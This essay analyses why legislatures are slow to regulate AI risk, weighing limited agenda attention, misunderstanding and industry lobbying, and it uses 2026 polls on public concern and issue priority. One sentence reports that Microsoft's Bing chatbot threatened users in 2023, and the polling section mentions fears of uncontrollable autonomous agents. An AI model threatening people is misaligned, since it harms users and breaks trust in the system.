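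Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. Zhu measured public opinion with sixteen polls, and coverage with the *New York Times* front page and three television networks. Some issues competed with each other for attention, while between others attention moved in only one direction. Zhu's preliminary work also suggested that studies of a single issue had overestimated the effect of its coverage by 30% to 78%, because they left out competing issues. But Zhu had to estimate public opinion for most of the 48 weeks by drawing straight lines between polls. The three issues also accounted for only about 40% of the poll answers, so people could have shifted their attention to or from problems outside the model.

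Later studies reached similar conclusions. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, examined four months of Twitter, blogs and online news after the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014, and found that attention to some subjects displaced attention to others. Winson Peng and Zhu studied about 60 years of the American public agenda and found that issues mostly competed, rather than helping one another or coexisting, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an announcement from the research centre that Zhu directed. However, this competition is partly a result of the survey question, since people asked to name the most important problem have to leave most problems out.

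### An illustration: twenty problems and five bills

A hypothetical legislature has time for five major bills in a session, and its leaders score 20 problems for urgency out of 100. The fifth-highest score is 75, and AI risk comes eighth with 60. If each of the top five problems gets one bill, the legislature has no time left for AI risk that session.

During the session, three reports on AI appear. Every legislator reads them, believes them and becomes more worried, while the scores of the other problems stay the same.

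| Stage | AI risk's score | Its rank | Does it get a major bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 8th | No |
| After the first report | 65 | 8th | No |
| After the second report | 72 | 6th | No |
| After the third report | 76 | 5th | Yes |

The first two reports raise the score by 12 points without producing a law, while the third raises it by only 4 and produces a bill. Legislators understood the danger better after each report, and the third would have achieved nothing without the first two. An observer might miss this and conclude that legislators had not understood the danger until the third report, or that the first two were useless.

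AI risk could also move up if other problems went away. At its original score of 60, the legislature would have to settle or drop three of the seven problems above it. After the second report, settling any one of the top five would be enough. Better information and a shorter queue can therefore combine to move a problem up, and information matters most for a problem already close to the cut-off. A new crisis has the opposite effect. If a war, such as the one with Iran, took up the time needed for two bills, AI risk would lose its fifth place even though nobody had become less worried about it.

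Real legislatures are less rigid than this. Members can work late or attach a short clause about AI to a defence bill that will pass anyway. A duty to report incidents might fit in such a clause, but a licensing system would probably need a major bill of its own. The cut-off would therefore hold back the most demanding measures first.

### Problems, solutions and political willingness

The illustration also assumes that the legislature has a bill ready for every problem on its list. John Kingdon, who introduced the idea of the focusing event, thought this was often untrue. In his account, three fairly independent streams of activity have to meet before a proposal gets onto the agenda. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies this account to AI.

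In the problem stream, an accident, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme lead officials to see a condition as something government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work on possible solutions, often for years, and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the people who would have to approve them. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the views of whoever is in office. Some campaigners and politicians, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to join the three streams when they get a chance. An AI accident would therefore not open a policy window if specialists had no workable proposal ready, or if the government disliked the one they had.

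Schiff looked for traces of this process in 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents, most of them from the executive branch, ran to about 2,300 pages, and Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. The study covers American policy before ChatGPT, so it shows how officials first defined the subject but may not reflect what they think now.

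Almost all the documents mentioned ethics (57, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for international competition), but it was the most frequent theme in only 12, while innovation was the most frequent in 40. The most common "problem" was how to realise the benefits of AI. Nearly 96% of the events officials mentioned belonged to what Schiff calls the traditional approach to technology policy, such as technical advances or military rivalry. Only ten documents mentioned any event of the other kind, such as a protest, scandal or disaster. Officials hardly mentioned the well-known warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

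Many documents recommended attention to ethics in their opening pages but offered few specific measures. Schiff suggests that officials found some proposals technically unworkable and others, such as reducing inequality, politically unacceptable. In 2019, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical concerns, but said it was unclear how to do this. More attention from leaders would not by itself have provided a method.

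These figures do not directly measure interest in AI risk. Schiff counted military security and misuse by hostile actors as traditional concerns, although both can involve large-scale harm. Schiff also labelled the paragraphs alone, and the study mostly left out speeches and negotiations in Congress.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Members of Congress tended to post more about AI after the public did, but only when the public discussed AI in general or its economic side, not its ethical and social effects. Politicians may therefore respond to interest in a technology without taking up the public's worries about it. Posting a message takes only a minute, so the study shows little about how Congress divides its scarce time for legislation.

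### Acting while leaders look elsewhere

One objection to the attention view is that governments don't need their leaders' attention for everything. Parallel processing lets specialists act while the president and Congress are busy with something else. The agency that regulates vehicle safety can work on driverless cars under its existing powers, and in Schiff's documents it combined concerns about safety and privacy with support for innovation. American military and intelligence bodies were also unusually active in setting out ethical concerns about AI.

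Baumgartner and colleagues note that states can sometimes act on a problem that has not reached the national agenda, and many American states have passed AI laws. Campaigners who fail in one place can try another. Baumgartner and colleagues also expect abrupt changes to be more common in individual programmes than at the top of government, so someone who watched only the president and Congress would miss many of them. This is because changes inside one specialised community often don't spread to others.

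The objection is a good answer to the claim that governments can do nothing about AI while a war or an election occupies their leaders, but a weaker one to the claim that they cannot do anything very large. Specialists work within their agencies' existing laws, and Jones and Baumgartner argue that major changes need the president, Congress or the courts. An agency cannot refuse a licence for a powerful model until Congress has given it the authority, and a US state cannot negotiate a treaty with China. Working out of the public eye also tends to protect existing arrangements, because it gives companies with staff who follow every technical consultation an advantage over campaigners who can attend only a few.

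## The rival views: misunderstanding and organised opposition

Some campaigners doubt that scarce attention explains slow action on AI risk. They think officials already spend plenty of time on AI but misunderstand what makes it dangerous. Others think companies, competing governments and legislators who can block a bill would resist strict rules even if everyone understood the danger and had time to deal with it.

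### Attention to the wrong risks

Lawmakers talk about AI a great deal, as the growth in hearings and state laws shows. Campaigners who blame misunderstanding say that most of this talk is about biased decisions, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) and, more recently, cyberattacks. They argue that few officials have ever seriously discussed whether people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The congressional roundtable of April 2026 partly supports this. The account on Rep. Min's website describes the discussion as turning "toward the existential", but most of the individual worries mentioned earlier were about narrower problems.

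According to these campaigners, officials often assume that very powerful AI is decades away and that the companies building it know how to control it. Anyone who believes both has little reason to put AI risk ahead of inflation or hospital waiting lists.

The misunderstanding view is a serious challenge to the attention view. In the earlier illustration of a legislature with time for five bills, AI risk scored 60 for urgency and missed out. But that score depended on what legislators believed. If they had expected a real chance of catastrophe within a few years, they might have scored it 95 and found the time, as governments did for COVID-19. On this view, AI risk ranks low because officials misjudge it, so a quieter year would not help much. Legislators who think of AI mainly as a source of fake images would probably use any spare time to pass a law on fake images.

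However, the word "misunderstanding" implies that the campaigners are right about the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI because no past data exists to check the estimate against. An official who has read both sides and agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor already has the information, so another briefing may not change their mind.

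### Briefing British lawmakers one by one

If misunderstanding is the obstacle, explaining the risk to lawmakers should change their positions. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has been trying this in Britain since late 2024. Its staff meet lawmakers, explain the risk and ask them to sign a public statement. The statement cites a warning by scientists and company heads about the risk of extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

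Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. About one in three of those she met agreed to support the campaign, although people in Parliament had told ControlAI that nobody would sign such a strongly worded statement.

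By February 2026, ControlAI had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with their staff, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author report that the total had reached 125 by 5 May, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They put the success rate at about 48.5% among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff. Both declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. Fortune (2026) also reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign.

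These results are better than sceptics predicted, but they are weak evidence about lawmakers in general. ControlAI mostly contacted people who did not know it, and its success rate counts only those who accepted a meeting. If a group wrote to 1,000 lawmakers, met 150 and persuaded 75 to sign, its success rate would be 50% among those it met but only 7.5% among those it contacted. The other 850 may have been too busy or thought the idea absurd. A fairer test would take everyone who agreed to a meeting, brief a random half straight away and the rest six months later, and compare the two halves before the second round of briefings.

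A signature also doesn't reliably show that someone changed their mind. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, partly because they saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues and recruitment became easier. Some later signatories may have been worried all along and waited until it was safe to say so. The rise in the success rate from one in three to almost one in two could therefore be due to safety in numbers as much as to better explanations.

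A 45-minute briefing explains the risk to lawmakers, but it also gets busy people to think about AI for 45 minutes. García Martínez calls capacity "the main limiting factor" in lawmakers' knowledge of AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and members of the House of Lords often have less help. The results of the briefings don't show whether the information or the attention mattered more, and they fit the attention view nearly as well as the misunderstanding view.

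### From signatures to policy

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, because it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez has since tried to suggest practical steps earlier in the conversation.

Some supporters have taken such steps. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who drafted it with ControlAI's help, has also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) also credits the group's briefings with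 a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, though holding a hearing takes much less agreement than passing a law.

Even after more than 100 lawmakers had backed the campaign, the British technology department said that AI was already regulated and that its position had not changed, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

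Lawmakers' signatures can be a step towards a law. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005 to demand a binding climate law. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. But about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs during the campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent just over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates won between five and ten signatures. The comparison suggests that a campaign may need to make its issue a priority for constituents as well as explain it to their representatives.

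### Why companies and governments might resist

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million a year and reduce risk by an amount worth $20 a year to each of 200 million adults. The rule would cost $1 billion a year and bring benefits worth $4 billion. Few people would give up an afternoon to campaign for a benefit of $20, but each company could spend millions fighting the rule and still save money by defeating it. More information would not remove this imbalance, because a voter who understood the rule perfectly would still gain only $20 a year. Public attention might help if it led enough voters to punish politicians who sided with the companies.

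The AI industry spends heavily on lobbying and also spends money on elections. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This exaggerates the imbalance, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings are not on the public record. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies, but the industry still had far more opportunity to explain its side to the people who run departments.

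Lobbying can also take up the limited time that legislators and their staff have for learning about AI. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules. Such visits may teach aides a lot about AI, but mostly from the companies' point of view.

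Opponents can also resist a rule by asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled, and that similar demands could delay rules on AI. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that rules should rest on empirical evidence and science. Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters opposing the bill, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

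People who ask for evidence may be sincere, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them all alike. Even a sincere demand can be hard to meet when companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that make companies disclose more. If companies can block those rules too, their opposition may keep officials ignorant.

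Governments have their own reasons to resist. Suppose each of two countries would most like to develop AI quickly while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back alone. Both would rather hold back together than race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Explaining the danger to both would not be enough if neither could check that the other was keeping its promises.

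Campaigners who blame misunderstanding can reasonably reply that whether a country wants to win the AI race depends on what its leaders believe would happen to the winner. A leader who expected to lose control of the winning system would no longer want to win, so competition between governments may partly result from misunderstanding.

### Lobbying over New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, shows how companies can affect a safety law after legislators have voted for it. The bill, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans. Companies could not release a model if their own tests showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. After the bill passed, industry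 groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, saying it would be ineffective. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on such bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

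New York's procedures gave opponents a second chance. The governor can wait until the end of the year to sign or veto a bill, and can meanwhile negotiate changes, known as "chapter amendments", with its sponsors without disclosing the details. The San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists took advantage of both the delay and the undisclosed negotiations. In December, Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of a California law, SB 53, which legislators there had already changed substantially at the request of AI developers, City & State (2025) reported. New York's legislators won back a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the bill that month and, in March 2026, signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

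It is less clear how much of this was due to lobbying. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, blamed pressure from big technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Hochul's office said that New York was leading with common-sense laws in the absence of federal leadership, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that Hochul's changes went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Hochul may also have wanted to spare companies two different sets of rules, or to avoid a conflict with President Trump, who was about to sign an order aimed at undercutting state AI laws.

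Even so, neither ignorance nor lack of time explains the rewrite very well. Legislators had studied the bill before passing it, and the governor's staff found time to redraft it. The opposition weakened the bill without killing it, so someone who counted only whether AI bills pass would record New York as a success and miss the changes.

### A crowded agenda or a blocked one in Washington

Congress was a harder case in September 2026, when AI companies had recently disclosed a series of safety incidents. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Technology executives were also calling for regulation (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). But Trump still opposed regulation, and senators had not agreed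 on what a law should do (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

Two weeks later Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board with the power to set binding standards. This procedure saves time, but any one senator can block it, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz said he shared the concern about safety, but that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and described AI as a race with China.

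One senator stopped the bill while attention was high, which supports the opposition view, but less strongly than it first appears. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and amendments, and a committee chairman who is writing a rival bill has an obvious reason to object. Cruz had been negotiating that bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and both disagreement and the election calendar were delaying it. Their talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

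The executives' calls for regulation do not show that corporate opposition had ended either. On the day of Warner's request, Trump and technology executives signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and left legislation for later. A company can sincerely want some regulation and still fight a rule that would delay its next product. It may also support a weak federal law in order to override stricter state laws.

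### What each view predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Change | If misunderstanding is the main obstacle | If scarce attention is the main obstacle | If organised opposition is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone explains AI risk clearly to lawmakers | Many change their position | Most already supported action and still give it low priority | Many may agree, but those who can block a bill still do |
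| AI moves up the agenda | Governments act more, but often on the wrong risks | Governments act on AI risk | Bills still fail or lose their strictest provisions |
| A war or recession takes up leaders' time | Little changes, because few leaders were trying to deal with the risk | Action stalls even though people are as worried as before | Little changes, because opponents were already blocking strict rules |
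| Opponents accept a compromise | Little changes until officials see why the law matters | The bill still waits for time | The bill passes |

The predictions about briefings are the easiest to test, because campaigners can choose whom to brief and when. A test of the attention view has to wait for crises such as wars or recessions. The opposition view is the most at risk of becoming impossible to disprove, because its supporters could count any failed bill as a sign of opposition and dismiss any bill that passes as too weak to matter. A fair test would record before a vote which provisions companies most wanted to remove, and then check which ones survived.

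More than one explanation can be true of the same bill. Suppose a strict law needs three things in the same year: enough legislators who understand the risk, a place on the timetable and no determined opponent with the power to stop it. If the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 40%, and they are independent, the chance of a law is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. An information campaign that raised the first figure to 100% would double the chance of a law to 8%. The law would probably still not pass that year, and observers might wrongly conclude that the campaign had achieved nothing.

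The obstacles can reinforce one another. Legislators with no time to study AI depend more on what lobbyists tell them, and companies that keep safety problems private make the risk harder to understand. The obstacles can also come one after another. In Britain, ControlAI first had to persuade lawmakers that the risk was real, and Sobel's bill then faced a shortage of parliamentary time. Even with enough time, it could fail because the government or the companies opposed it. New York's legislators had overcome the problems of understanding and time by June 2025, but Hochul's changes then weakened their bill. A campaign that works in one place may therefore fail in another, or stop working once it has removed the first obstacle.

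## What polls show about concern over AI and its priority

Public opinion could help explain slow action on AI risk if voters aren't worried about it, or if they are worried but want governments to deal with other problems first. American polls from 2026 show that most people are worried, but few put AI ahead of prices, political leadership or the war with Iran. The share who do depends greatly on how the pollster asks.

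### How worried Americans are

In September 2026, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Some 91% said guardrails for AI were important, and only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop for now.

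Other pollsters got similar results. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults that month and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News Poll of registered voters in May, 40% called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

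People can agree with such statements without giving up anything else they want, because the questions cover one subject at a time. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards did mention slower development, but many people would probably expect that burden to fall on the companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people are likely to argue the opposite.

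The available answers also affect how worried people appear to be. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, also offered the answer that AI would not affect their lives, and 25% chose it. Only 30% said AI would make their lives worse, and 28% said better. The two pollsters surveyed different groups a few months apart and used different wording, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap.

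Echelon's respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity than on themselves, and 43% expected it to harm humanity on balance. This may be one reason worry about AI rarely becomes a priority, since people who expect AI to harm the world but not their own household have less reason to put it ahead of concerns such as rent.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

When Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem, no more than 1% of respondents named technology in any month from March to September 2026, and in four of those seven months fewer than 0.5% did. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters a similar question in October. The pollsters had no separate category for AI, and all the answers they sorted under "other" came to 2%. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their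 local candidates for Congress talk about. Economic issues were named by 29%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

People may leave AI out of their answers to open-ended questions because it doesn't come to mind. Echelon avoided this problem by showing voters a list of 16 issues that included AI and asking which was the biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, so forgetting can't explain much of its low rank.

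Many more people choose AI when they can pick several issues. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote, and 35% included AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). By comparison, 85% included the economy, 69% healthcare and 64% the Iran war. These figures may cover only registered voters, since EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives slightly lower ones for all adults, such as 83% for the economy. The difference is too small to affect the ranking.

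In the same survey, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be among the next Congress's highest priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). Many more voters prioritized lowering the cost of living and ending the war, and somewhat more prioritized reducing the budget deficit. About the same share prioritized investigating the Trump administration, which House Democrats were planning to do if they won, and fewer prioritized supporting the president's agenda.

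| How the pollster asked (2026) | Economy or living costs | Healthcare | Iran or the Middle East | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem (Gallup, September) | 31% | 3% | 7% | 1% |
| Choose the biggest issue from a list (Echelon Insights, June) | 39% | 4% | not listed | 1% |
| Say which issues are among the most important in your vote (AP-NORC, October, from EconoTimes) | 85% | 69% | 64% | 35% |
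| Say what should be among Congress's highest priorities (AP-NORC, October, from Sanders and Catalini) | about 80% | – | about 70% | about 40% |

Gallup's figure for AI covers all answers about computers and technology. Echelon's 39% combines voters who chose the cost of living with those who chose jobs and the economy.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Suppose every voter rates the importance of living costs at 9 out of 10, healthcare at 8 and AI at 7. If a pollster asks for the biggest problem, every voter names living costs and AI gets 0%. If the pollster asks which issues are important, and voters include anything they rated 7 or higher, AI gets 100%. Real voters disagree, so real results are less extreme, but 1% on the first question and 35% on the second can both be accurate for the same public.

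Healthcare went from 3% to 69% between the same two questions. Crime, terrorism, abortion and the environment were each at 1% or 2% in Gallup's September figures, though many Americans care about them. However, the open question only partly explains AI's low rank. AI also ranks low when voters can choose several issues, and only about half as many said AI was important to their vote as said healthcare was.

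Questions that let people rate each issue separately tend to produce the highest numbers. Gallup asks voters how important each issue will be to their vote for Congress, and they can give every issue the top rating. Before the 2018 congressional elections, majorities of registered voters rated 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important, the top two of four ratings. A high rating for AI regulation is therefore not very informative unless the pollster asked about other issues in the same way. The Fox News figures on urgency have this weakness as a measure of priority.

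Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, has an explanation similar to the attention view for why people worry about AI but rank it low. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down. Yet according to techyes (2026), Tyson said that AI and data centres were not among the top issues when people were simply asked what was on their minds. He thought there was only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the main issues in a very active period. These polls can't confirm that other issues are causing AI's low rank, since AI might rank just as low in a quiet year.

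The misunderstanding view can also account for these figures. People who are somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival may think the danger is remote. If most of Quinnipiac's 73% expected a catastrophe within five years, it would be odd for so few Americans to call AI the biggest problem. A pollster could test this by asking the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and how AI ranks against other problems. If those who expect it soon rank AI much higher, informing people about timing might raise its salience. If they still put prices first, scarce attention would be the better explanation.

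### Whether AI's rank is rising

Concern about AI has grown. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) cites an earlier Quinnipiac survey from March 2026, in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025. The figure was 53% in September, so most of the growth had happened by the spring.

Salience did not grow with concern. In March, after the rise in concern, fewer than half a percent of Americans gave Gallup an answer about technology. The figure was back at 1% in August and September, but a change that small could easily come from sampling or rounding.

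Answers to Gallup's question can change quickly when a problem starts to affect most households. The share of Americans who named an economic problem rose from 17% in January 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Mass job losses from AI might have a similar effect.

Some forecasters expect a large rise in the share of Americans who name AI or technology as the most important problem. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the prediction site Metaculus, the combined estimate of 96 people for January 2028 is 11.7%, slightly more than the 10% who named immigration in September 2026. One reason the forecasters list for a lower number is that the public is focused on the economy, immigration and government.

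### What people mean by "AI"

Voters who say that AI matters to them may be thinking of catastrophe, their job, a building site near their home or what their children do online. Most of the polls do not ask people to choose between these, so it is hard to say how much of the concern is about AI risk.

When Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Both could be forms of AI risk, but they call for different measures. A government might limit who has access to a model to stop criminals from misusing it, but that would do little about a system that its own developer could not control.

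At least as many people worry about losing jobs to AI as about losing control of it. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to the March Quinnipiac University Poll. In AP-NORC's September survey, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks on the highway day and night. About half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, so people did distinguish between aims even though they could call all of them important.

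Data centres, which house the computers AI companies depend on, cause the most direct local conflict. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, EconoTimes reports. Part of the opposition seems to be to AI itself. In Echelon's June survey, 62% of voters opposed a local data centre for AI, compared with 53% who opposed one for services such as online searches and video streaming, and 57% who opposed a nuclear power plant.

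Most complaints about data centres, however, have little to do with AI risk. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes residents angry about noise, falling property values, and energy and water use. In Echelon's survey, 78% said it was definitely or probably true that data centres put too much strain on the local power grid, and 74% that they used too much local water. A politician could satisfy these voters by moving the building to another county or making its owner pay for a new power line, but neither would make the models that run there safer.

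There is less evidence on children's safety. Echelon found that 68% of voters would support a law allowing only people over 16 to use AI, while 18% would oppose it. Supporters might fear cheating at school, harmful conversations with chatbots or something else. Like a ban on a particular data centre, an age limit would leave companies free to train whatever models they liked.

These differences affect how politicians might respond if AI became a higher public priority. If it did so because people were angry about electricity bills, legislators could respond by focusing on those bills. Although 35% counted AI among their most important voting issues, that answer alone doesn't show how many of them would favour a candidate for supporting licences or audits.

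### How far wording and arguments change opinion

Support for AI safety rules does not seem to depend on one particular wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it had an interest in finding wordings that won support. But Quinnipiac and Fox News, which don't campaign for regulation, also found large majorities in favour of government action. The institute's respondents were choosing between AI policies, so the results don't show how they would rank AI against other issues such as healthcare.

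Echelon asked voters whether they would support an AI data centre in their community, then showed them six arguments in favour, on topics such as water use, jobs and access to computing. The argument that data centres bring in billions in local tax revenue did best, with 42% finding it very or somewhat convincing. When Echelon asked the original question again, opposition had fallen only from 62% to 58%, and support had risen from 27% to 31%.

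That is a small effect for six arguments read one after another. The arguments may not have caused it, because Echelon had no comparison group that answered the question twice without reading them. Voters had also just answered questions about possible harms from data centres, which might have made them harder to persuade. Campaigners who want to raise concern about AI risk face a different task, since most people already agree with them. They would have to show that a message moves AI up people's list of priorities and that AI is still there some weeks later, not just that people found the message convincing.

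### Which questions are the best guide to votes

People can call an issue important without it affecting their vote. AI can change how someone votes only if the candidates differ on it, the voter knows this, and the difference outweighs all their other differences. If both candidates promise the same thing on AI, even a voter who ranks it first may be unable to choose between them on that issue.

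Many Americans don't see either party as the better choice on AI. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. This gives politicians an opening to win people over, but for now it makes it harder for voters to act on their concern.

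Questions that ask for a single top issue are probably the best guide to what a campaign will be about, because candidates will spend most of their limited time on what voters care about most. They are less useful for finding an issue that could decide a close race. If two candidates say much the same about prices, a voter may choose between them on the issue that comes fourth or fifth. Pollsters would find that issue with a list question but not with an open one.

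Asking voters how they would react to a politician's position can show which position would reduce a candidate's support. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like them. Among Democratic voters, 75% dislike such officials, compared with 44% of Republican voters. These answers don't show how much support a candidate would lose, because a voter may dislike an official's view on data centres and still vote for that official. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47% said so of the situation in Iran, according to EconoTimes.

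A more direct method would be to show people pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes, healthcare and other issues vary at random. If candidates who support strict AI rules win noticeably more often than otherwise similar candidates who oppose them, AI can affect votes even if nobody names it as the biggest problem. Researchers could also compare the effects of licences, job protection and limits on data centres. The choice would still be hypothetical, and real voters often know much less about the candidates than participants would. Determining whether AI decided any actual races in November 2026 would require election results as well as polls.

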